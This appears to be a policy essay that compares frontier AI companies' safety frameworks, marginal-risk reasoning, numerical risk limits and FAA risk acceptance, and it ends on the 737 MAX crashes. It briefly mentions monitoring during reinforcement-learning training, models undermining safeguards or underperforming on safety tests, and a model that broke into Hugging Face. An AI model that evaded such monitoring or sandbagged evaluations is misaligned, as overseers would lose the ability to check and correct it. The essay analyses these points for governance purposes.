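OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains all three. It covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up research into better models. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human guidance.

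OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One of the four things it considers is the risk that other companies' models already create.

The framework doesn't define "sufficiently". OpenAI chooses a test and a passing score for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include the scores. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The 2023 version had a cruder rule that was easier to check. Fortune reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

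Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quoted and graded all twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The table uses their quotations for the other four companies.

| Framework | Trigger | Required safeguard | Words for "enough" | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | High: security controls, plus protection against misuse in biology and cyber. Critical: safeguards during development too | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Help measured against 2021 tools; self-improvement is Critical at five times the 2024 pace |
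| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | A capability threshold | The next "AI Safety Level" of protection | Attackers "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases the danger, compared with other tools | A fixed schedule for repeating tests |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A "Critical Capability Level" | Recommended security levels, and release measures that it "may include" | Not defined; no acceptance criteria at all for misaligned models | A security scale from the research institute RAND |
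| Meta, 2025 | A model could enable a listed catastrophe | At the top level, access for a few experts only | Risk reduced to "moderate levels" | None for the size of the harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | A listed misuse risk | Refusals and monitoring, not tied to levels | Shutdown is possible if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

Companies revise these texts often, so the dates matter. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber ability, and a month later xAI published the final version without the capability thresholds. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework in February 2026.

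OpenAI has been adding to its 2025 text. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, but admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. The reviews give the company more points at which it can stop a model, but the standard is no better defined than before.

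### Capability as a proxy for risk

Frameworks use capability as a proxy for harm because the two tend to rise and fall together and developers can test capability before release. A model that can't help anyone make a pathogen adds almost nothing to the risk of an epidemic. As models improve, an attacker's chance of success grows, and at some point the developer can no longer rely on the model's weakness and needs safeguards instead.

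Aircraft certification also uses software levels in place of a risk figure that nobody can measure. The aviation standard specifies the work that each level requires, but OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. It required the company to halt further development until it had specified them.

OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still working out what a Critical model required when it already had one. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. Eleven days later, Constantin reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later with stronger protections, as described in its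 *Safety overview* (2026).

The simplest way the proxy can fail is through a wrong measurement. OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that starts at a certain level of ability stays off if the developer's estimate is too low. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as an earlier model, Sol. The monitoring checks every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

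Developers can allow for some measurement error. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find better ways to draw them out. It was similarly cautious with Astra, acting when it could not rule out the Critical level.

The threshold may also describe the wrong ability. OpenAI's High level for cyber refers to automating attacks or the discovery of flaws. The reviewer quoted above objects that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. Such a model would be dangerous without reaching the High level.

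Risk can also grow while the model stays the same. If twice as many ransomware groups used the same tools, the damage would double, but the model's score on a hacking test wouldn't change. Ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for monitoring outside changes such as more skilled attackers. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%.

Two models may also be equally able to disable their own monitoring even if only one tends to try. OpenAI treats undermining safeguards and underperforming on safety tests as research topics, without separate thresholds. Google DeepMind defines levels for misaligned models but calls them exploratory and attaches no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

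### Marginal risk, premise by premise

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- finds that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
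- announces the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune read the clause as meaning OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow that, but only under these conditions.

Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar clause. If another company had equally dangerous models and weaker safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Meta similarly promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matches existing tools wouldn't trigger a stop.

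The argument behind these clauses has four premises:

1. Attackers can already do a certain amount of harm with the tools they have (the baseline).
2. If the developer withheld its model, they would use those tools instead (the counterfactual).
3. The release therefore adds little harm.
4. A small addition is acceptable.

Suppose the annual chance of an engineered epidemic is 0.30% without AI, 1.00% with one company's model on the market, and 1.05% with two equally capable models from different companies.

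A model's measured effect depends on the baseline. Each model adds 0.70 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 0.05 compared with a world that already has the other model. OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold for High biological capability compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so later AI tools don't make the model's help look smaller. Its marginal-risk clause compares OpenAI's safeguards with those on rivals' current models.

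A fixed date also fits standard practice better. Ziosi and colleagues place setting the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before risk analysis. A baseline that rises whenever a rival releases a model changes the criterion after planning.

The counterfactual holds only if attackers would switch to the other model and that model stays available. If a rival has published its model's weights, nobody can take them back, so it is fairly safe to assume the model will stay available. That assumption is less safe if the rival sells access, because the rival can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model, and a regulator can order a recall.

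The other company can use the same argument. Each correctly calculates that withdrawing its own model would lower the annual chance by only 0.05 points, so both keep selling. Neither has considered a joint withdrawal, which would lower the chance by 0.75 points.

The harm a model adds is difficult to measure. A developer that calls it small may be relying on a study too weak to detect a large increase, such as the laboratory trial with 153 novices. A second model also gives an attacker an alternative when the first refuses a request or its developer closes the attacker's account.

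The last premise is a value judgement, and it depends on the total risk. If the existing risk is already too high, even a small increase is hard to justify. For example, a mine where workers face an unacceptable risk of death is still unacceptable after a change that raises the risk by only 1%.

### How the total grows while every step passes

If a developer compares each model only with what is already available, it can approve every release while the total risk climbs. Suppose it may release a model that raises the annual chance of an epidemic by no more than 10% of its current level. The chance starts at 0.30%, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

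| Releases so far | Annual chance | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.33% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.48% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.78% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 2.02% | 10% | 573% |

If five companies each released four models a year, this would take twelve months. With the baseline fixed at 0.30%, the second release would fail because it would raise the chance to 0.363%, 21% above the baseline.

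OpenAI's conditions limit this but don't rule it out. The framework doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in overall risk or set a baseline date for measuring it. OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer, which keeps it from becoming the worst, but the minimum falls each time a more careless company appears. Suppose OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 60%. Read literally, the conditions would let OpenAI go down to 61% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

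### The defence, and aviation's answer

There is a good case for judging a single decision by its marginal risk. Withholding a model that attackers can easily replace prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else, including people who defend computer networks. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, requires an extra 20% of computing, and a company that pays for safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't.

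A small difference in risk does not show whether the total risk is acceptable. A developer could avoid this problem by using today's baseline to estimate what one safeguard achieves and a fixed baseline to decide whether the remaining risk is too high.

In aviation, another operator's lower standard doesn't justify accepting a risk. An airline can't keep weak landing-gear struts in service on the grounds that a competitor's are weaker, and the boundaries in the FAA's risk matrix don't change when one carrier becomes careless. Regulators do compare new airliners with earlier ones, but they use a fixed historical rate, so a 10% increase would fail at the first step.

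The airline's excuse also fails because each airline's accidents add to the total. Grounding its faulty aircraft prevents their accidents, whatever its competitor does. With deliberate misuse of AI, the marginal argument has some force that it lacks in aviation, because an attacker who can't use one model may use another.

That argument doesn't work for harm that a model causes by itself. If one company's agents break into a hospital's computers and a rival's agents break into another's, the second break-in adds to the harm of the first. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement. The main fear in that category is that abilities will grow faster than the developer can oversee them, and no outside attacker is choosing between companies' models.

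### Anthropic's conditional pause

The same reasoning about rivals affects whether a company will stop development when its safeguards fall short.

| Framework | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards; nothing on withdrawing a released model |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a released model as a last resort |
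| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor |
| Meta, 2025 | Stop development if mitigations fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI, 2025 | It "may temporarily fully shut down" a system |

The table omits Google DeepMind because its framework had no comparably clear commitment. Stelling and colleagues scored the other four at 50% on this point and DeepMind at 25% or less.

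Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports on the company's models. It dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That pledge was already qualified, because the marginal-risk clause in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower the safeguards it required of itself.

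The reason for the change is competition. If the most careful company stops alone, its rivals carry on and the field advances almost as fast. The company that stopped loses revenue, and with it some of its capacity for safety research and its influence over what others do. On this view, an unconditional pause greatly weakens the company and protects hardly anyone. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it can stop without a less careful developer taking over the frontier, so the condition limits the pause to cases where it could help.

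The AI policy publication Transformer titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The change is open to at least three criticisms. First, it removes the duty to pause when the race is closest, which is when a company has the strongest motive to cut corners. If three companies are level, none has a significant lead, so none would stop under this rule, even if all three believed that everyone should. Second, a company that wants to continue has a motive to underestimate its own lead. Third, outsiders used to need to know only about Anthropic's safeguards to judge whether it was keeping its promise, but now they also need to know how far its rivals have got, which is usually secret.

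Stelling and colleagues found that developers had also weakened commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless developers publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

A promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and developers did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and later described the competitive disadvantage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies will therefore sometimes pause without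 a binding promise, but outsiders cannot predict when.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way to remove the competitive penalty for caution. All developers would agree on capability limits, and each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed one. The first limit would depend on whether the developer could reliably monitor what a model does. If every company accepted the limits, none could cite a less careful rival as a reason to go ahead.

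Their proposed measure, perplexity, is another proxy. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and Altman and Brockman would combine it with other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and, according to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

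### Grading the frameworks on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, first published their grades in December 2025. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered the subject as well as possible. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

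One group of criteria covers risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and severity of harm.

| Developer | Whole framework | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
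| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | Below 10% |

Anthropic had the best framework overall but was among the weakest on risk tolerance. Meta led on tolerance because it described the outcomes it must try to prevent for each kind of risk, which earned it 75% for a tolerance expressed in words. xAI, which gave a figure for misuse but none for loss of control, got 50% on the same criterion.

No developer scored above 10% for combining severity with probability. OpenAI, for example, says how many deaths count as severe harm but not what chance of them it would accept. Nearly all scored 0% for seeking outside advice on their tolerance. The researchers argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one indirectly when it chooses its safeguards. Outsiders then have nothing to compare that choice with and can't easily see whether the standard is getting weaker.

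The scores measure the quality of the written frameworks, so a company with careful internal practices and a short framework can score lower than one that ignores its detailed promises. The researchers also checked whether a framework contains a threshold but not whether the threshold is in the right place, so a dangerously high limit could score higher than no limit. They derived the criteria from an earlier proposal by SaferAI, and they disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The website AI Lab Watch ranked the companies differently, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, although it considered more than the frameworks.

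The researchers call their standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a young field. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would reach 75% in governance, so companies could improve a good deal by borrowing from one another. It would reach only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerance, because even the best practices in the twelve frameworks are weak there. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the EU Code, with a section for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but each company still has to set the limit itself.

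## Should frontier AI have a numerical risk limit?

A numerical risk limit is the highest probability of a given amount of harm that somebody will accept over a given period. It works as a limit only if they set it before the assessment. Aviation regulators hold every airliner manufacturer to a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. Frontier AI has no equivalent. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state an "X% chance of Y amount" of deaths or economic damage, but they don't give values for X and Y, and neither do the other main proposals.

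### What the number has to cover

A percentage alone doesn't define a risk limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries and lists the choices behind each one.

A numerical risk limit first needs a time period. The shorter the period, the lower the limit should be, because the same activity has less time to do harm. Twelve months might suit AI companies, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a one-year limit could miss an attack that began with a model's help. The limit also needs a geographic area. US nuclear regulators look at the population within 50 miles of a plant, but an AI model's users and their victims can be anywhere.

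The number also depends on how many dangers it covers. US rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the old limits. If an AI developer had a separate limit for every kind of attack, it could meet them all while its total risk grew with the number of limits.

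For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They would set the limit as an absolute number rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They don't settle which baseline to measure the increase from.

Once those choices are made, a limit might read like this, with invented figures: "Over any twelve months, this model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the chance of an attack anywhere in the world that kills at least 1,000 people, compared with the tools available in 2021."

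### Three ways to use a limit

Koessler and colleagues would use the limit mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator chooses the limit, models how an attack would unfold, and works out how capable the model would have to be to push the risk over the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Suppose ten groups each attempt such an attack once a year. Under the limit above, the model could raise each attempt's chance of success by at most one in a million. Biologists would then have to judge which score on a laboratory test corresponds to that increase.

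This would give capability thresholds a justification they now lack. It could also loosen some of them, because developers tend to ask whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and not how likely that is. But Koessler and colleagues want the limit only to inform the thresholds as long as risk estimates are unreliable. A company could then keep a threshold that was too lax by its own estimates if the ability had large benefits or the company had good reason to distrust the estimates. That is realistic, but a company under commercial pressure will usually be able to find such reasons.

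*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) goes further and makes the limit a condition of release. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement taken from this paper, in which regulators compare developers' risk estimates with a tolerance set in advance.

Touzet and colleagues themselves argue that for some harms the probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove it. They point out that aviation doesn't rely on probabilities alone. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely engines fail. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence because nobody can verify them.

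Touzet and colleagues concede that no one can yet prove such things about an AI model, because no one can list all the ways it might fail. Taken literally, a zero limit would therefore forbid any model that might cause one of these harms. But a developer could meet a more modest pass-or-fail test by switching off each safeguard in turn and showing that the others still stop the attack.

### Borrowing a number

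Regulators in other industries have set their numerical risk limits in three ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at the risks people already take, such as driving. A few compared costs with benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry or country, and many therefore share the same limit on one person's risk of death, one in a million per year. Their limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary much more.

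| Rule | Unacceptable above, per year, for 1,000 deaths | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Netherlands, nuclear power | 1 in a billion | No second figure |

The British and Swiss figures differ by a factor of 100,000, so a government that borrowed a limit would still have to explain its choice. The Dutch figure comes from a formula that lowers the allowed probability a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to 100,000 deaths, it allows a probability of 1 in 10 trillion per year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate for an epidemic of that size is 0.3% a year, which is 30 billion times higher. Nobody could show that a model adds less risk than the Dutch formula allows.

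Shipping regulators instead used airline revenues to estimate how much benefit aviation brings for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because company revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. The method would also let a developer take more risk as its sales grew, which is undesirable in a limit meant to withstand commercial pressure.

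### The argument for a limit

The argument rests on three premises:

1. A limit expressed in deaths or money makes different risks comparable.
2. It makes developers accountable, because a result above the limit demands a response.
3. It can't drift to suit a product launch, because somebody set it before the results came in.

OpenAI's framework doesn't measure different risks in a common unit, so nobody can tell whether its "High" level for cyberattacks carries as much risk as its "High" level for biology. The company may therefore be spending too much on one and too little on the other. But Koessler and colleagues admit that developers could fix this by estimating both risks and comparing the results, so the need for comparability is a reason to make estimates but not to set a limit.

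Holding a frontier AI developer accountable requires a numerical risk limit. Without one, a developer that estimates a risk at 1 in 20,000 can call it low, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the developer must add safeguards, withhold the model or openly break the rule. Outsiders can hold the developer to the limit only if they can examine the estimate.

The premise about drift holds if the developer can't change the limit. A company that sets its own limit can revise it between models, as companies already do with capability thresholds. If a regulator sets the limit, the developer has a stronger motive to adjust its risk estimate instead.

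### One estimate under five rules

The most serious objection is that estimates of AI risk are too uncertain to compare with any limit. The invented limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a model adds between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of such an attack. That range spans three orders of magnitude, compared with about two for the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues, where the estimates could draw on police records.

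If the logarithm of the added chance follows a bell curve, the median estimate is 1 in 316,000. The mean is much higher, 1 in 35,000, because a few very high possible values raise the average. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) suggest judging how much a model helps an attacker by comparing either the mean or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. The table also includes the median, alone and with two safety margins.

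| Rule | Figure to compare with 1 in 100,000 | Result | Risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 316,000 | Pass | None |
| Median, multiplied by a margin of 3 | 1 in 105,000 | Pass, barely | None |
| Median, multiplied by a margin of 10 | 1 in 32,000 | Fail | 68% |
| Mean | 1 in 35,000 | Fail | 65% |
| Upper end of the range | 1 in 10,000 | Fail | 90% |

On this evidence, there is a 71% chance that the true risk is below the limit, but the model fails three of the five rules. If a regulator set the limit but let the developer choose the rule, the developer's choice would largely determine whether the model passed.

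The mean is the natural choice for anyone who wants to limit the expected number of deaths. However, about two-thirds of it comes from the worst 5% of possibilities, which experts know least about. Even if the experts ruled out everything beyond their range and treated each order of magnitude within it as equally likely, the lower mean of 1 in 69,000 would still exceed the limit.

Using the upper end of a risk estimate can block a harmless model, as it can on a risk matrix. That may be fair, since the developer is best placed to pay for the missing research. A safety margin is easier to apply, but someone has to choose its size. Koessler and colleagues say it should be larger for harms that are graver and harder to reverse. That is a reason to prefer a margin of 10 over one of 3, but it doesn't prove that 10 is enough.

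When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues call for more work with a larger sample. This is good advice for an uplift trial, where roughly four times as many participants would halve the width of the interval. But researchers can't enlarge the sample of mass-casualty attacks, so the alternatives there are more safeguards, a delay, or an override by somebody with authority. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. For an estimate this wide, that seems more sensible than an automatic ban, provided that the bonus of the person notified doesn't depend on the launch.

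### False precision and low estimates

A figure such as "1 in 316,000" may rest on the guesses of nine people, even though it looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when organisations use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. The comparability premise concerns those same uses, so the objection weakens that part of the argument for a limit.

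Defenders of a numerical limit can reply that words such as "unlikely" leave even more uncertainty unstated when nobody ties them to a rate. Publishing the full range of estimates and the method used to produce it avoids most of the false precision. Raman and colleagues ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, arguing that waiting for reliable data could mean waiting until the harm has happened.

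The incentive to underestimate risk is harder to remove. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check the figures, or that developers bring in outside assessors and split each risk into steps. For a biological attack, different people would estimate the AI's effect on planning the attack and on acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent, so no single assessor would determine the total.

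Splitting the estimate among several assessors won't help if they all underestimate the risk. If five assessors each underestimate their step by 40%, the product falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the unbiased figure, and a model 12 times over the limit would pass. The assessors therefore have to be independent of the company as well as of each other. Regulators would also need to contribute their own knowledge, because companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

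Another objection is that a general-purpose model is like electricity, whose producers can't foresee every use and aren't responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues answer that a regulator can apply the limit only to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable. The limit would then not cover slower harms, such as discrimination, which would need separate rules.

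### Who may choose the number?

Koessler and colleagues think governments should ideally set the limit for AI, as they do in aviation, because most people at risk are outside the company, and a regulator has more legitimacy and better incentives to protect them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society must first agree on which risks are worth which benefits, and that this discussion is largely missing. Without it, the paper claims, AI companies can use the vocabulary of safety engineering for thresholds nobody can verify.

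No existing body clearly has authority over a risk that crosses every border. A limit set in Washington would also determine how much danger people in Lagos must live with. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Raman and colleagues say experts in fields such as national security and human rights should help set such thresholds. A numerical limit set this way would still be a political compromise, as the British and Swiss figures presumably were.

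The best reply to the objection about legitimacy is that companies already choose how much risk to accept. A developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon, even if it never wrote the figure down. If the government can't set a limit, the decision stays with the company, which has a weaker claim to make it than the government does.

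This reply doesn't solve the problem of uncertainty. A company that releases a model may have no risk figure in mind, and its decisions may not fit any single limit. For example, it might release a model whose risk could be as high as 1 in 10,000 and hold back another whose risk could not exceed 1 in 50,000. With a written limit, the inconsistency would be visible, or the company would have to explain what benefit justified the difference.

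### Where the field stood in 2026

Ziosi and colleagues found little research that gives risk estimates for frontier AI. Developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU Code requires, and rarely explain how they would combine several risks into one judgement. The review proposes no numerical limit, and lists as an open problem how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm. It cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as an overview of existing consensus on risks and practices, but reports no consensus on how much risk is acceptable.

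Ziosi and colleagues treat companies' inconsistent use of criteria as a failure of implementation, which developers and regulators could correct without waiting for better science. Some developers could begin at once. For example, Stelling and colleagues describe one that already explicitly scores its risks but earned 0% for risk tolerance because it never stated which score would be too high.

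## Who may accept the remaining risk in aviation

Even with a numerical limit, somebody has to decide what to do when a risk is close to it or over it. The FAA requires more senior managers to make that decision for higher risks. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 show how such a system can fail.

### Three levels of authority

The FAA's order on safety risk management specifies what level of official may accept the remaining risk when a hazard affects more than one FAA division or staff office. The level depends on the hazard's region in the risk matrix.

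| Initial risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The associate administrator who heads the division, the assistant administrator who heads the staff office, or the chief operating officer of air traffic control |
| Medium | Managers in the affected offices who have responsibility and authority for the matter |
| Low | Whoever each office's own guidance names |

The level of manager who must accept a risk depends on the initial risk, before anyone adds new controls. If a software change would cut a high risk to low, a top manager must still accept the high risk, because it lasts until the change is in place. Otherwise the FAA wants the decision made as far down the organisation as possible, by someone with authority over the matter, such as the power to stop an operation or pay for a fix.

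Air traffic control has a stricter rule for existing hazards. Staff must tell the chief operating officer about any high-risk ones and the interim steps they have taken. The chief operating officer then either approves those steps and accepts the risk, or orders the operation to stop.

The table has two large exceptions. A division may apply its own criteria to a hazard that stays within that division. The FAA may delegate risk acceptance for airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect or change a type of aircraft, or to operate it differently. A fault in a single airliner type can fall under both exceptions.

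### Signing, and letting things continue

A planned change can't go ahead without a manager's signature, but letting a known hazard continue counts as accepting it, whether or not anyone signs. Otherwise, a manager could avoid responsibility by not signing while aircraft kept flying. But the rule also makes it easier to accept an existing hazard than a new one, because accepting an existing hazard takes no action.

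The FAA's order is also vague about who has accepted the risk in such a case. It attributes the acceptance to "management officials and/or the FAA", so the agency can accept a risk without any particular person having done so. The Senate Commerce Committee found that for several years the FAA had repeatedly let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of aircraft whose airworthiness was unknown. By the order's logic, the FAA accepted that risk every day the aircraft flew, even though nobody knew how large it was.

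### Approving a control is a separate decision

An official who approves a control promises to put it in place, but that approval doesn't include accepting the risk that remains. The same person may do both, but the tasks often belong to different offices. The FAA's 2024 guidance lists them as separate steps, with a separate memo for acceptance.

If the FAA had assessed the helicopter route near Reagan airport before the 2025 collision, the office that draws the charts could have approved moving the route. Someone in air traffic control would still have had to decide whether helicopters could use the old route until the new chart came out. People who confuse the two decisions can think a hazard is settled once a fix is approved, months before anything has changed.

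The FAA requires officials to approve the controls for a risk before anyone accepts the risk, so a manager cannot accept a low residual risk based on a safeguard that no office has agreed to provide.

### Checking the forecast afterwards

An office that accepts a medium or high risk has to track it. The monitoring plan specifies who will do this, what data they will collect, how often and for how long, and it sets the targets for judging whether the forecast was right.

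The airline with the weak landing-gear struts would have to base its target on cracks rather than collapses. With new struts it expects only one damaging collapse a century, so it would learn almost nothing from counting collapses for decades. At one collapse per hundred cracks, the forecast implies about one crack a year. The chance of finding four or more in a year would then be only about 2%, so the airline could set a target of at most three and reopen the analysis if it found a fourth.

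Interim periods also need monitoring, because a fix can take longer than planned. For system-wide hazards that the FAA tracks centrally, an office that misses a deadline for a control must give a new date and justify the delay.

### What companies decide and what the FAA decides

Airlines and manufacturers accept risks in their own operations. Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA's rule on safety management systems, requires a company to name an accountable executive with final authority over its operations and to identify which levels of management may accept safety risk. The rule doesn't specify those levels, so one airline may reserve high risks for the accountable executive while another lets its head of maintenance accept them. The FAA applied Part 5 to airlines first and extended it to aircraft manufacturers only in 2024, years after the MAX accidents.

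A company that accepts a risk must still follow the FAA's rules. The FAA decides whether a design meets the certification standards, whether a fault calls for an airworthiness directive, and whether to ground a fleet. It may also assess a hazard independently to check a company's work.

The FAA also delegates some of its own tasks. Every new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue these certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after months of data on production quality. A few weeks later, the FAA itself approved the design of a new 737 MAX version, the MAX-7, after performing or directly reviewing significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

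Delegation played a part in the MAX accidents. The aircraft had new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then handed final approval back to Boeing late in certification, according to an inspector general's report described by Insurance Journal (2020). FAA certification engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash, when some of them first saw how it worked as a whole.

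### The forecast after Lion Air

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to the flight computer, and the MCAS software had responded by pushing the nose down.

Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It warned of a steep dive and a possible crash and referred crews to procedures they already had, according to a briefing for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). By then the FAA had also decided that the permanent fix was to redesign MCAS. It made both decisions before it finished estimating the risk.

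That estimate was made with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a method for forecasting the accidents that a known fault will cause. A Corrective Action Review Board at the FAA's Seattle certification office reviewed the analysis, dated 3 December 2018, on 11 December. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* made the results public in September 2020. Democratic staff produced the report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

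The FAA predicted that without a fix to MCAS, even with the emergency directive in force, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, or about one every two years. The crashes would kill more than 2,900 people, including some on the ground. The prediction assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft.

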